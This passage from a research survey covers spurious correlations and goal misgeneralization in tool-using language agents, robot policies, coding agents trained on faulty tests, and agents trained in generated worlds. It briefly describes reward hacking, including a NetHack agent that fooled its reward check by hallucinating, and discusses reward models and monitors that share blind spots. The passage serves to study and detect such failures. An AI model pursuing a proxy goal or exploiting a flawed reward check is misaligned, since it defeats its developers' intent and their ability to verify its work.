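where the sum runs over the tools T, π(T | x) is the probability that the agent chooses tool T, and the last factor is its chance of success with that tool. If the agent solves a problem 90% of the time with or without a search, its expected reward is 90% however often it searches, so this reward does not discourage needless searches. Yang and colleagues call tool use spurious when a cue makes the agent much more likely to choose a tool that gives it no advantage on the question.

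To measure this, they gave the trained agent each mathematics problem twice, once with the cue and once without. The problems came from DeepMath, the source of the training problems, and from GSM8K, a separate collection. Each cell in the table gives the figure with the cue, then without it.

| Cue in training | Search rate, DeepMath | Search rate, GSM8K | Accuracy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tags | 23.4%, 1.7% | 9.5%, 0.0% | 81.6%, 93.4% |
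| Web-index tag | 22.6%, 2.7% | 40.1%, 0.9% | 83.0%, 84.4% |
| "Reference" tag | 9.5%, 1.8% | 21.3%, 1.2% | 86.4%, 89.2% |

The largest effect was a rise of 39.2 percentage points in the search rate on GSM8K. Adding a cue at test time raised the search rate by at most 1.8 points for agents that had trained without one.

The web-index tag added about 39 searches per 100 GSM8K problems but only 1.4 wrong answers. The agent's mistakes would mostly be on problems it also got wrong without the tag, so methods that start from an error set would have few errors caused by the tag to learn from. The answer tags lowered accuracy more, by 11.8 points, but raised searches by only 9.5 points. Even if every extra search had turned a right answer into a wrong one, that would explain only 9.5 points of the loss, so the tags must also have affected the agent in some other way.

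The training data would have been even less revealing. The cue appeared on all the factual questions and on nothing else, so searching because of the cue looked the same as searching because the question was factual. The researchers could detect the correlation without any failures because they had planted it and knew which words to add and remove.

They also varied how often the answer tags accompanied factual questions rather than mathematics problems in training. Searches on DeepMath rose by 21.7 points when the correlation was perfect, 12.1 at 90%, 11.7 at 80%, and zero at 70%. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in only 2% of the levels made a large difference, so the share of exceptions that an agent needs probably varies widely between tasks.

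### Which cues the agent learned

Yang and colleagues also reversed the design by attaching programming cues to the mathematics problems, but the agent did not learn a similar habit of calling Python. The cues were the header of a notebook cell, a line that opens many Python scripts, and a tag with the word "code". The largest rise in Python calls on factual questions from the original source was 5.2 points, but an agent trained without that cue also showed a rise of 4.1 points.

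According to the researchers, the difference arose because the agent had learned to search effectively but not to use Python effectively for mathematics problems. During training, its accuracy on factual validation questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%.

The programming cues might also have been weaker, so the researchers swapped the two kinds of cue. When the search cues accompanied the mathematics problems, the agent formed no clear habit of calling Python. When the programming cues accompanied the factual questions, searches on mathematics problems rose by at most 3.5 points. The shortcut seems to have required both a tool that the agent had learned to use and a cue whose meaning suggested that tool. The evidence is limited because the agent learned only one of the two tools and each condition had a single training run.

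If the finding about meaning holds more widely, it would help methods that ask a language model to propose spurious features. The model might plausibly guess that a web-index tag prompts an agent to search. It would be less likely to think of a tag with no obvious connection to searching, but such a tag would also be less likely to mislead this kind of agent.

### A penalty for each needless call

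To remove the habit, Yang and colleagues had a second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each tool call was necessary. The new reward was

r = (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary calls).

A correct answer thus received a reward of 0.5 after one needless search and 0 after two. With this reward, the agent searched on at most 0.3% of the mathematics problems that contained a cue. Its accuracy on GSM8K problems with the web-index tag rose from 83.0% to 92.8%.

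The judge only has to determine which calls a question requires, so the penalty can repair the agent even if no one has identified the misleading cue. But the results with this reward cover only mathematics, so they don't rule out that the agent learned to search less on every kind of question. The judge's verdicts could also help people discover the correlation if they treated each needless call as an error and looked for what the affected questions had in common.

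### Robots that follow the camera angle

The same failure is easier to see in robots. A generalist robot policy is a network that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for many tasks. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied policies trained on Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a collection of over a million robot episodes from many separate projects. In a simulator, they told three such policies to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently tried to pick up a can of Coke instead, a task from a different part of OXE.

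Nobody had planted this correlation, and the researchers could notice it because the robots visibly did the wrong task. The researchers do not identify which features of the scene caused the mistake, and they leave finding the specific correlations in such large collections to future work.

Their explanation starts from the way OXE was put together. Each project filmed a few tasks in its own laboratory, so the background and camera position reveal which project an episode came from, and therefore which tasks are likely. Xing and colleagues measure the link between a relevant factor u, such as the task, and an irrelevant factor v, such as the viewpoint, by

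2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)),

where I is the information that the two factors share and H is the uncertainty about each factor alone. If the collection consists of two equally large parts with no tasks or viewpoints in common, and the two factors are independent within each part, this equals

4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum, in bits, of the uncertainty about u and about v in each of the two parts. With one task and one viewpoint per part, C is 0 and the link is perfect. With four equally likely tasks and four equally likely viewpoints per part, each of the four uncertainties is 2 bits, so C is 8 and the measure falls to one third. The viewpoint still reveals with certainty which part an episode came from, though, because I(u, v) is 1 bit in both cases. Variety within each part makes that bit a smaller share of what the policy has to learn, and only overlap between the parts removes it.

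The researchers tested this in LIBERO, a simulated robot benchmark, by deliberately correlating camera position with object position. More variety within each part and more similarity between the parts both reduced reliance on the camera, except that variety in object positions did not help a policy that received no written instructions. More variety can also hurt performance. When the number of viewpoints rose from two to ten but each task had its own viewpoint, one policy's success rate on new combinations fell to zero.

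They also built the correlation into the training data for a real robot arm. The data showed one task from one camera position and a second task from another, and the test swapped the positions. People scored how strongly the robot tended to do the task that had been paired with the camera position in training.

| Training data | Shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, each from its own position | 0.6 | 0.2 |
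| The same, plus a third object filmed from both positions | 0 | 0.75 |
| The same two tasks, plus artificial images from the other position | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Demonstrations with a third object were enough to teach the robot that camera position does not determine the task, even though the position still correlated perfectly with the original two tasks. Someone who suspects this shortcut could therefore weaken it without filming every task from every position.

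### Measuring a shortcut without running the robot

Policies trained on the same data can differ greatly in how much they rely on the viewpoint shortcut. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) repeated the LIBERO test with several policies, counting a shortcut when the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl that matched the viewpoint. SmolVLA, a small policy, took no shortcuts. When the researchers kept its design but replaced its pretrained vision-language model with PaliGemma, it took shortcuts very often. Higher general benchmark scores for the vision-language model did not guarantee fewer shortcuts, since the highest-scoring model also led to many.

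They also propose a measure called the action margin, which doesn't require running the robot. The policy receives an image from one task together with the instruction for the other, and the researchers record the network's internal activity just before it chooses a movement. The margin is

m = (distance to the instructed task − distance to the task that matches the image) / (distance between the two tasks),

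where each task's reference point is the average activity when image and instruction agree. If the activity is 6 units from the instructed task and 2 from the task that matches the image, and the two reference points are 8 units apart, the margin is 0.5. Positive values mean that the policy leans towards the image.

Across 21 combinations of policy and camera distance, the ranking by action margin agreed closely with the ranking by actual shortcuts (rank correlation of 0.83). Action margin can therefore reveal a shortcut before the robot has failed. But the researchers had planted the camera cue and needed to know about it to build the mismatched pairs.

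Gerigk and colleagues blocked one source of information at a time in each layer and found that the image biases the policy towards the shortcut in the early layers. In SmolVLA, the instruction corrects this bias in later layers, but in the policies that take shortcuts, the correction is weak or reversed.

Their repair, task scrubbing, trains a small classifier to recognise the task from the image features alone, and at the same time trains the part of the policy that produces those features to make the classifier fail. The instruction then becomes a more reliable indicator of the task than the image features. Using the method requires knowing which task each demonstration shows, but not which visual feature reveals the task. It often removed the shortcuts completely, in simulation and on real robots.

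In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested another repair on a similar planted correlation. After ordinary training, their policy never completed the requested task from the exchanged viewpoint, and its shortcut score was 0.73. Their method, DILL, trains the policy to predict a representation of the coming moments that stays the same when the viewpoint, scene or image quality changes. With DILL, the success rate rose to 0.58 and the shortcut score fell to 0.05. The developers choose which changes the representation should ignore, so DILL relies on their guess about what is irrelevant.

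### Clustering failed episodes

All of these robot tests except the one with the spoon began with a correlation that the researchers already knew. Slice discovery for robots starts from failures instead. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, sort recordings of failures into categories that nobody defined beforehand. Their method has four steps:

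1. Starting at the moment of failure, move backwards and forwards through the video, keeping a frame only if its CLIP embedding differs enough from that of the last frame kept.
2. Give these frames to a vision-language model, which describes what happened and proposes a cause.
3. Have a language model group the proposed causes into named categories. Repeat this with several wordings of the instructions and merge the results.
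4. Assign each failure to the categories that fit it best.

The method clusters explanations rather than images. A video of a robot dropping a pot may look quite different from one of a robot dropping a potato, but both explanations would mention a failed grip.

The researchers applied it to three kinds of recording. The first was RoboFail, a set of kitchen tasks with 100 simulated failures and 30 real ones, for which experts had already defined eight categories. The second was 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses. The cars had human drivers, so the crash categories are not evidence of what a trained system has learned. The third showed a wheeled robot colliding with things in a simulated office.

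On RoboFail, a language model compared the proposed cause of each failure with the experts' explanation and judged that they agreed in 76% of the simulated cases and 57% of the real ones. The categories matched better than the individual explanations. Gupta and colleagues had a language model score the similarity Sᵢⱼ between each discovered category i and each expert category j, from 0 to 1, and calculated

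precision = average over i of the highest Sᵢⱼ, and coverage = average over j of the highest Sᵢⱼ.

Precision is low if a discovered category resembles nothing on the experts' list, and coverage is low if the method misses an expert category.

| Method | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| BERTopic, a standard method for clustering texts | 0.785 | 0.625 |
| BERTopic, with a language model naming the clusters | 0.875 | 0.875 |
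| One run of the new method | 0.818 | 0.900 |
| Several runs, merged | 0.920 | 1.000 |

These scores are based only on the categories' names and descriptions, so a category can match the experts' list perfectly and still contain episodes with the wrong explanation. The researchers warn that vision-language models may give plausible but incorrect causes.

In the office, the categories included thin protruding objects, walls without visible features, and gaps that the robot misjudged. The method found these categories without anyone having planted them. However, it needs failures to work from, and it doesn't compare them with successes. For example, a blank wall in 30% of the collisions would suggest a weakness only if the robot passed blank walls in fewer than 30% of its successful runs.

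An experiment with new training data provides better evidence that the categories were useful. The researchers collected 40,000 extra samples in the parts of the office that looked risky based on the categories. Further training on these samples cut the robot's failure rate from 46% to 18%, while training on the same number of samples from all over the office cut it only to 34%.

Even a correct category may not reveal a spurious correlation. "Blank walls" describes where the robot fails, as "forest" did for the bird classifier, but not what the robot had been using to judge distance in the rest of the office.

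### Testing the diagnosis with a repair

*Agentic-Teacher* (Teng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) goes further by testing corrections on the failed episodes. A coding agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol reviews a robot policy's attempts at a task, compares the failures with any successes, and looks for the moment each failure began. For example, a pot that falls during placement may already have been loose in the gripper. The agent then groups failures by that moment, the stage of the task and the apparent cause.

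For each group, the agent writes a program that takes control of the robot just before the mistake. The system restores the simulated scene at that point, runs the program, and returns the outcome so the agent can revise its explanation. Successful corrections become new training data for the policy. The table gives success rates on three simulated benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Original policy | Further training on its own successes | Agentic-Teacher |
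|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 79.4% | 81.4% | 87.8% |
| MetaWorld-10 | 80.4% | 85.2% | 90.6% |
| Three RoboCasa tasks | 0% | No successes to train on | 30.0% |

In a task with two moka pots, the policy failed to line up with a handle in 22% of its attempts before training, and no longer did so afterwards. Teng and colleagues say the agent categorised the failures accurately, but their evidence is the later improvement rather than a comparison with expert labels. The improvement also depended heavily on how they prepared the data. In one LIBERO test, the success rate was 0% after training on the agent's raw corrections and 95% after training on processed ones.

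A successful correction shows that the robot could still have completed the task from the chosen moment. It does not prove that the agent found the right cause, because a competent program might succeed from there whatever had gone wrong. Nobody deliberately caused the failures, and the system needs them to begin its search. The researchers list handling errors, such as hitting the rim of a basket or letting cheese slip, but no features that the policy had mistaken for part of the task.

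### Tracing failures to demonstrations

Influence functions can also help trace a failed episode to the training data. InfEmbed used them to estimate how much a training example affected the loss on a test example. *CUPID* (2025) uses them to estimate how much each demonstration affects a robot's performance. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes how CUPID traces a robot's successes and failures to the demonstrations that influenced them most. Engineers can then remove harmful demonstrations or choose useful ones from a larger collection.

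Agia lists separating spurious correlations in demonstrations as one of three uses of the method. Influence scores have an advantage over clustering failures here, because the robot learned the habit from the demonstrations. Suppose the same poster hangs in the background of 18 of the 20 most harmful demonstrations but only 30% of the whole collection. An engineer who noticed this would have a specific correlation to test. The scores don't identify the poster, so the engineer still has to compare the recordings. The robot also has to attempt the task first, so that there are successes and failures to trace.

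### When the reward is wrong

All of these methods treat a failure as evidence that the agent did something wrong. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* how unreliable that evidence can be. They studied SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks from real software projects. The agent reads a description of a problem, writes a fix, and earns a reward of 1 if the fix passes a set of hidden tests. The tests come from the project's own solution, and some reject other correct solutions.

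To find such tests, the researchers had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, compare every requirement in the tests with the description. If either model suspected a requirement, coding agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the description and ran the tests on it. A task counted as faulty only if a fix that the models considered reasonable failed the tests. Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 1,091 (55%) counted as faulty. Two of the researchers examined 45 of the suspected requirements without seeing the verdicts, and in 33 cases both agreed that neither the description nor the existing code determined what the test required.

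The faults were concentrated in the hardest tasks. In a training set of 512 original tasks, the untrained model never solved some in eight attempts. Of these, 74% had a faulty test that the researchers could not fix by clarifying the description, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. A method that gave the never-solved tasks extra weight, as JTT does with mistakes, would mostly emphasise wrong labels.

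Many developers do the opposite and drop the tasks that a model never solves. This removes few of the errors that affect training. Like the tool-using agent, the coding agent learned by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which makes several attempts at each task and compares their rewards. Before any scaling, the training signal for an attempt is

reward − average reward of the group.

If all eight attempts earn 0, every signal is 0, so the agent learns nothing from the task. If two attempts earn 1, the average is 0.25, so the signal is +0.75 for those two and −0.25 for the other six. A faulty test therefore does most of its harm when some attempts happen to pass it.

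In one such task, the description called for a warning that a feature would disappear, but didn't specify the wording. The hidden test required the exact sentence from the original project. All eight attempts in one group added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the sentence passed. Four of the other six failed only that test. Training favoured attempts that matched the original text over others that may have solved the problem equally well.

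A pass rate cannot show whether the agent deserved the rewards it received. Of the groups with a training signal, only 0.9% came from faulty tasks that the model never solved, while 19.5% came from faulty tasks that it sometimes solved. Dropping the never-solved tasks removed 40% of the faulty tasks but only 4% of the groups with a signal from faulty tasks.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a model with 9 billion parameters on different sets of 512 tasks and tested it on two other collections. The results are averages over three runs.

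| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original tasks, without those never solved | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |

Training on the audited tasks gave the best results on both collections, beating training on the original tasks by 2.4 and 2.7 points. On each collection, some runs on the original tasks scored as high as some runs on the audited ones, but every audited run had a larger average gain across the two collections than every original run. The audited set also contained more hard tasks that the agent could solve, so the researchers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from those tasks and how much from removing faulty tests.

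Tests can also accept wrong fixes. About a quarter of the distinct fixes that passed on the audited tasks broke something the tests did not cover. Examining an agent's failures cannot find these errors, because the agent received the full reward for them. When the researchers added tests that caught a quarter of the wrong fixes, the trained model's scores on the two collections did not change detectably. The tests in those collections can also miss wrong fixes, so the scores may not show whether the model now makes fewer.

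Nobody had planted the faulty tests. The audit found them by comparing each requirement with the task description, without using the agent's failures to choose which tests to check. Here the reward itself favoured an irrelevant feature, unlike in CoinRun, where the agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. Changing only the wording of the warning would change the reward, so a check that used the reward as its standard would confirm that the wording matters, and someone has to read the task to see that it shouldn't.

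## Could they flag a hidden goal correlation in generated worlds that nobody has reviewed?

An agent can now learn in worlds that one model generates, from rewards that another gives, without anyone watching the episodes. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes such an agent, also called SIMA 2, which is a version of the language model Gemini trained mainly on recordings of people playing video games. It receives a written instruction and a stream of video frames and responds with keyboard and mouse actions, sometimes with written reasoning.

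In one experiment, the worlds came from Genie 3, which generates an interactive 3D scene from a text description or a first image. SIMA 2 attempted tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. A reward model based on Gemini rated a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, using a rubric that covered completing the task and avoiding unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counted as success. SIMA 2 then trained on its scored attempts. In another experiment, set in a video game, Gemini also chose the tasks.

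The team trained the agent in urban worlds and tested it in natural ones, with tasks such as reaching a red mushroom. Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks. These gains don't rule out a proxy goal, because Genie 3 also generated the test worlds and the same reward model appears to have scored both sets of tasks. A habit that suited the way Genie 3 places objects could have raised scores in both the urban and natural worlds.

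*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the Qwen Team, describes a language model that simulates environments in text. The model reads the history of an episode and the agent's latest action, then writes what the environment would return, such as a terminal command's output. The team derived 4,000 simulated environments from a small pool of real episodes on OpenClaw, a platform for agents that handle e-mail, files and schedules. Each environment has a task and a generated rubric for judging the final state. After training in these environments, an agent improved from 65.4 to 69.7 on one test of such work and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another.

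The team's search experiments show how a regularity in generated worlds can shape an agent's habits. The team instructed the simulator for 1,000 fictional worlds to leave complete answers out of its search-result snippets. An agent trained in those worlds went from opening 2.5 full pages per episode to 4.0. An agent trained with a live search engine went from 2.5 to 1.5, because real snippets often contained enough information. The habit of opening more pages did no visible harm, since the agent trained in fictional worlds scored 50.3% on a test of real web research and the other agent scored 45.6%. But a generator could also create regularities that nobody intended.

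Good results in real environments show that an agent learned something useful, but they cannot rule out a spurious habit that does little harm, like the needless searches that Yang and colleagues produced with a planted tag. The Qwen Team therefore overstates the case in arguing that such results remove the worry that an agent has exploited quirks of the simulator.

### What a person would have to review

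For each episode, a system like SIMA 2 can store the instruction, the video, the actions, any written reasoning and the score. A text simulator can store the starting state, every action and response, the rubric and the reward. These records contain most of the information needed to assign group labels, but not in a form that anyone can count. CoinRun's program stored the coin's position as data, but a generated video shows the lollipop's position only in its pixels.

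Reviewing every episode is impractical. At one minute each, 100,000 episodes would take about 1,667 hours to watch, or about 42 40-hour weeks. In the 4,000 simulated OpenClaw environments, an episode could last up to 50 turns, so one attempt at each could produce 200,000 turns to read.

Literature searches found no trial of slice discovery or bias discovery on episodes from generated worlds, although an unpublished one may exist. In the closest work, Gupta et al. and Teng et al. sort failures recorded in real settings and conventional simulators.

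### When the proxy goal earns full reward

An agent that pursues a proxy goal succeeds wherever the proxy and the intended goal coincide. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define which worlds can expose it. Let V(π, θ) be the reward that a policy π, the agent's rule for choosing actions, can expect in world θ under the intended goal. Let Ṽ(π, θ) be the same quantity under the proxy goal. A world is non-distinguishing if every policy that maximises Ṽ(π, θ) also maximises V(π, θ). It is distinguishing, with margin C, if some policy that maximises Ṽ(π, θ) has

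V(π, θ) < max V(π′, θ) − C,

where the maximum runs over all policies π′.

Suppose a mouse earns 1 point for reaching a piece of cheese, and the proxy goal is the top left corner of the maze. If the cheese is in that corner, the shortest route to both is the same, so the mouse earns the same reward whichever goal it pursues. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there earns nothing when the cheese is elsewhere. Worlds that distinguish the two goals in this way are the agent's equivalent of exceptions to a spurious correlation.

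The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises average reward. Let α be the share of distinguishing worlds in training and β their share in later use, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that training finds a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. If α ≤ ε, one policy that meets this standard pursues the proxy goal everywhere, and in later use

V(π, use) < max V(π′, use) − βC.

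The proxy policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing worlds and at most 1 in distinguishing worlds, so its average loss in training is at most α. With α = 0.001, β = 0.9 and C = 0.8, it loses at most 0.001 in training and more than 0.72 in use. The theorem shows only that such a policy can be nearly optimal in training. Whether training produces it depends on how the network learns.

The second theorem replaces average reward with regret, the reward an agent misses compared with the best policy for that world:

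G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ).

Minimax regret training looks for the policy with the lowest regret on the worst mix of worlds that an adversary could choose. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of that minimum satisfies

V(π, use) ≥ max V(π′, use) − ε,

however rare distinguishing worlds were at the start. The adversary could have chosen the very mix of worlds that the agent meets in use, so the agent's regret there cannot exceed its regret on the worst mix. The lowest possible regret on the worst mix is zero, because a policy that knows which world it is in could act optimally in each one.

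An agent that sees only video frames does not always know which world it is in, so some regret is unavoidable. The guarantee weakens if the adversary's mix of worlds involves more unavoidable regret than the worlds in use. The guarantee also covers only worlds that the adversary can choose. If a generator never produces a lollipop away from the till, an adversary limited to its output cannot choose such a world.

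### Searching for the rare worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in small mazes. For ordinary training they used domain randomisation, which draws worlds from a fixed mix. They varied the share of distinguishing worlds from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and tested the agents in distinguishing worlds.

| Task | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing worlds that domain randomisation needed |
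|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

The regret-based methods search for useful worlds during training. Prioritised level replay stores the worlds with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them. ACCEL does the same and also randomly edits the stored worlds. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method learned the intended goal when 1% of the worlds were distinguishing. With exact regret values, ACCEL was robust in all three tasks at every share of distinguishing worlds tested, even 1 in 100,000.

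In those experiments, the edits could not turn a non-distinguishing world into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed such edits, ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralization even if the original mix contained no distinguishing worlds. This is encouraging for generated worlds, because a developer can use the generator to make new worlds instead of waiting for distinguishing ones to appear. Abdel Sadek and colleagues name generative models as a possible source of training worlds, but they tested only mazes that a conventional program produced.

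### Regret in place of error

Regret can be used for agents the way error is used for classifiers, and it is more informative than a count of failures. If nobody could complete a task, an agent that fails it has zero regret, so impossible tasks are not flagged as suspicious. Failures of skill still are, because an agent that gets stuck in a doorway on the way to a reachable target has as much regret as one that walks to the wrong object.

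In a maze, a program can calculate the best possible reward exactly. Elsewhere someone has to estimate it, and one method uses the agent's own history:

estimated regret = highest reward ever earned in this world − current average reward.

This estimate can fail in the distinguishing worlds, where it matters most. Suppose an agent follows a proxy goal, reaches the real target by accident in 5% of its attempts, and tries each distinguishing world eight times. Its chance of at least one success in a given world is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. In the other 66% of these worlds, the highest reward so far is zero, so the estimated regret is also zero, as it would be for an impossible task. If the log held only one attempt per world, the estimate would be zero everywhere.

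The problem arose in the Keys and Chests task, where chests are much rarer in the distinguishing worlds, so an agent seldom earns a high reward there by luck. ACCEL with estimated regret did worse on this task than domain randomisation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think ACCEL's greater freedom to edit worlds made its result worse.

They also assume that the reward is correct in the distinguishing worlds, just as slice discovery assumes correct labels, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an example from the dungeon game NetHack, which Klissarov and colleagues reported in 2024. An agent that had to find a character called the Oracle took drugs that made it hallucinate, and something next to it then appeared as the Oracle. The reward function checked only for the Oracle's image beside the agent, so it signalled success.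 A search through failures or high-regret episodes would have missed these episodes.

SIMA 2's reward model may have a similar weakness. The team adjusted the model's rubric until its scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of episodes. If one episode in 1,000 is an exception, a small set would probably contain none, so the agreement is weak evidence of how the model scores exceptions.

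### A red rug in 100,000 episodes

In a hypothetical example, an agent trains for 100,000 episodes in generated houses, where it must reach a lantern. In all but 100 episodes, the lantern stands on a red rug. In those 100, the rug is elsewhere in the house. The agent has learned to head for rugs, so it fails in all 100. It also fails in 5% of the other 99,900 episodes for unrelated reasons, such as getting stuck in a doorway.

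The log contains 4,995 + 100 = 5,095 failures, of which 100 reveal the proxy goal. These exceptions make up 2% of the failures and 0.1% of all episodes, so they are about twenty times as common among failures as in the whole log. But a person who watched 50 random failures would expect to see only one exception, and it might look like an accident. If filtering by regret could also exclude 2,000 failures in houses where the lantern was out of reach, the share would rise to 100 in 3,095, or about 3%.

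The average reward would barely help reveal the proxy goal. An equally skilled agent that sought the lantern itself would succeed in 95,000 episodes, compared with 94,905 for the one that heads for rugs. If the lantern had stood on a rug in every episode, both agents would have succeeded equally often, and none of the rug-seeking agent's 5,000 failures would have revealed its proxy goal.

Ordinary failures can also dominate a real log. *Failing Forward* (2026) classified a sample of robot failures by their earliest cause. A vision-language model drafted the labels, and people corrected them. Failed grasps accounted for 63%, so any failures caused by a proxy goal would have been among the other 37%.

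### A possible search

Someone who had never thought of rugs could combine the classifier methods into a search of the log:

1. Describe the episodes in words.
2. Have a language model propose features that may accompany success.
3. Test each feature's link with the reward on episodes held back for this purpose.
4. Rank the features.
5. Generate a few new worlds in which a high-ranking feature is somewhere else.

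The descriptions should cover what surrounds the target, where the agent went and where it stopped. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) gives some evidence that a model can produce them. Claude Opus 5.5 reconstructed 18 failed navigation episodes from raw logs and camera frames. It found that in 11 of them the agent had chosen the most conspicuous match for the instruction at a junction and never gone back. Reports on an agent that heads for rugs might look similar, but they could mention the wrong turn and leave out the rug at the end of it. The search also needs descriptions of successful episodes for comparison.

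For the second step, a language model would read batches of descriptions without the rewards, much as UNMASK's language model reads texts with their labels. Its proposals would then depend less on what sounds plausible, so "the lantern is on a rug" could appear on the list even though no one would have guessed it. The list could not include features missing from the descriptions.

The third step requires answers to two separate questions, the first being whether the feature accompanies the reward. If the agent never reached a rug in the 4,995 unrelated failures, it earned the reward in 94,905 of the 95,005 episodes that ended on a red rug, or 99.9%, and in none of the others. This link would be visible even if there were no exceptions, but everything else that usually lies near the lantern would have a similar score.

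The other question is whether the agent fails more often when the target and the feature are apart. Answering it requires exceptions and very accurate descriptions. The table shows what happens if the descriptions omit some of the rugs under the lantern but never include one that isn't there.

| Rugs overlooked | Episodes recorded as "lantern not on a rug" | Failures among them | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
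| None | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 1% | 1,099 | 150 | 13.6% |
| 10% | 10,090 | 600 | 5.9% |

The failure rate in the remaining episodes is 5.0%. If 10% of the rugs are overlooked, the 100 exceptions are mixed with nearly 10,000 ordinary episodes that also have no recorded rug. Holding back 30% of the log for testing gives about 3,027 episodes with no recorded rug. Of these, 180 are failures, compared with about 154 expected by chance. The probability of an excess at least this large is roughly 0.01. In a search through 500 features, about six unrelated ones would show equally strong evidence by chance, so the rug would probably not be flagged after controlling the false discovery rate.

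If only 1% of the rugs are overlooked, the held-back episodes contain 45 failures, compared with the 17 expected by chance, a gap that is easy to notice. Asking one direct question about every episode, as SemSlicer does for texts, might reduce the error rate to that level. But someone must propose the rug before the question can be asked.

The order of the list depends on the scoring formula. Suppose 2,000 episodes involve a narrow doorway and the agent fails in 40% of them. PlaneSpot's score, error rate times number of errors, is 0.4 × 800 = 320 for the doorway and 1 × 100 = 100 for the rug. Ranking by failure rate alone would put the rug at the top, along with many features that occur in only two or three episodes, all of them failures. If the rug were always next to the target, there would be no exceptions from which to calculate its failure rate. Such features need a separate list, because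 testing whether the agent depends on them requires a new world.

In the last step, the developer generates houses with the lantern in plain view and the rug across the room. If the agent's true failure rate were still 5%, the probability of five failures in five worlds would be 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. Five new worlds could therefore provide clearer evidence than the whole log. Testing 50 features in ten worlds each would take 500 episodes, 0.5% of the original number. Moving the coin in CoinRun exposed a proxy goal in the same way.

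Detecting a weaker tendency takes more worlds. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 15%, the developer would need about 140 worlds with the rug moved and 140 with it left in place. If the tests confirm the proxy goal, the developer can also add the new worlds to the training set, where they would supply the missing exceptions to the correlation.

Earlier work gives some support for each step but not for the combination, and the chance of losing the rug grows with each step. If each of the first four steps independently kept the rug with a probability of 80%, the rug would reach the final test only 41% of the time.

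### Legitimate clues and the intended goal

Most features that accompany a reward are legitimate cues for finding it. Lollipops are found near shelves of sweets, so an agent looking for a lollipop is sensible to head for the shelves. If a developer moved the shelves, even an agent with the intended goal would change its route, so a change in behaviour alone doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

This is why the lantern must be in plain view in the new worlds. An agent that uses the rug as a clue to find the lantern will go to the lantern once it's visible, while an agent that has learned to seek rugs will walk past it. A person still has to judge the results, but for perhaps 50 features instead of 100,000 episodes.

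That judgement depends on knowing what the goal was. The theorem in *ZIN* implies that nobody can tell from a log of rewarded episodes whether the developers meant the lantern or the rug if both goals explain the rewards equally well. Agents like SIMA 2 have an advantage over the CoinRun agent here because each episode comes with an instruction in words. The rubrics in *Qwen-AgentWorld* also add information beyond the rewards, since they describe what a finished task should look like.

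The written goal may still be wrong or vague. If a model sets the tasks and writes "go to the rug with the lantern", the rug is part of the instruction, although no person decided to include it. Someone should therefore read a sample of the instructions and rubrics. This takes much less time than watching the videos, but it is still human review.

### Blind spots that the models share

In *SIMA 2*, the agent, the task setter and the reward model are all based on Gemini, and the same company built Genie 3. If these models have similar associations, each could hide evidence of the correlation. The generator might never show the lantern away from the rug. The reward model might credit the agent with finding the lantern when it has only reached the rug. The model that describes the episodes might write "a lantern on a rug" even when only one of them is present.

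If the reward model wrongly gave full reward in just half of the 100 exceptions, the log would contain 5,045 failures, and only 50 (1%) would reveal the proxy goal. The other 50 exceptions would train the agent to stand on a rug. The diagnoses in the study of navigation failures have the same weakness, because Claude Opus 5.5 both controlled the agent and explained its failures, without independent human annotation.

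One reply is to use models from different developers. The Qwen Team had models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI judge simulated responses, and the three judges ranked the simulators almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.99. But the judges could compare each response with the real environment's output. An unreviewed generated world has no such reference, and models that learned from similar data could all make the same mistake.

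Human checks are a better safeguard if people watch episodes from the new worlds, where the lantern and the rug are always apart. A random sample of 500 episodes from the log has only a 39% chance of including any of the 100 exceptions. A person who watched ten episodes from the new worlds could see where the agent went and whether the reward model had rewarded it for reaching the wrong object. This check still works only for features that the earlier steps have found.

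### Features without a name

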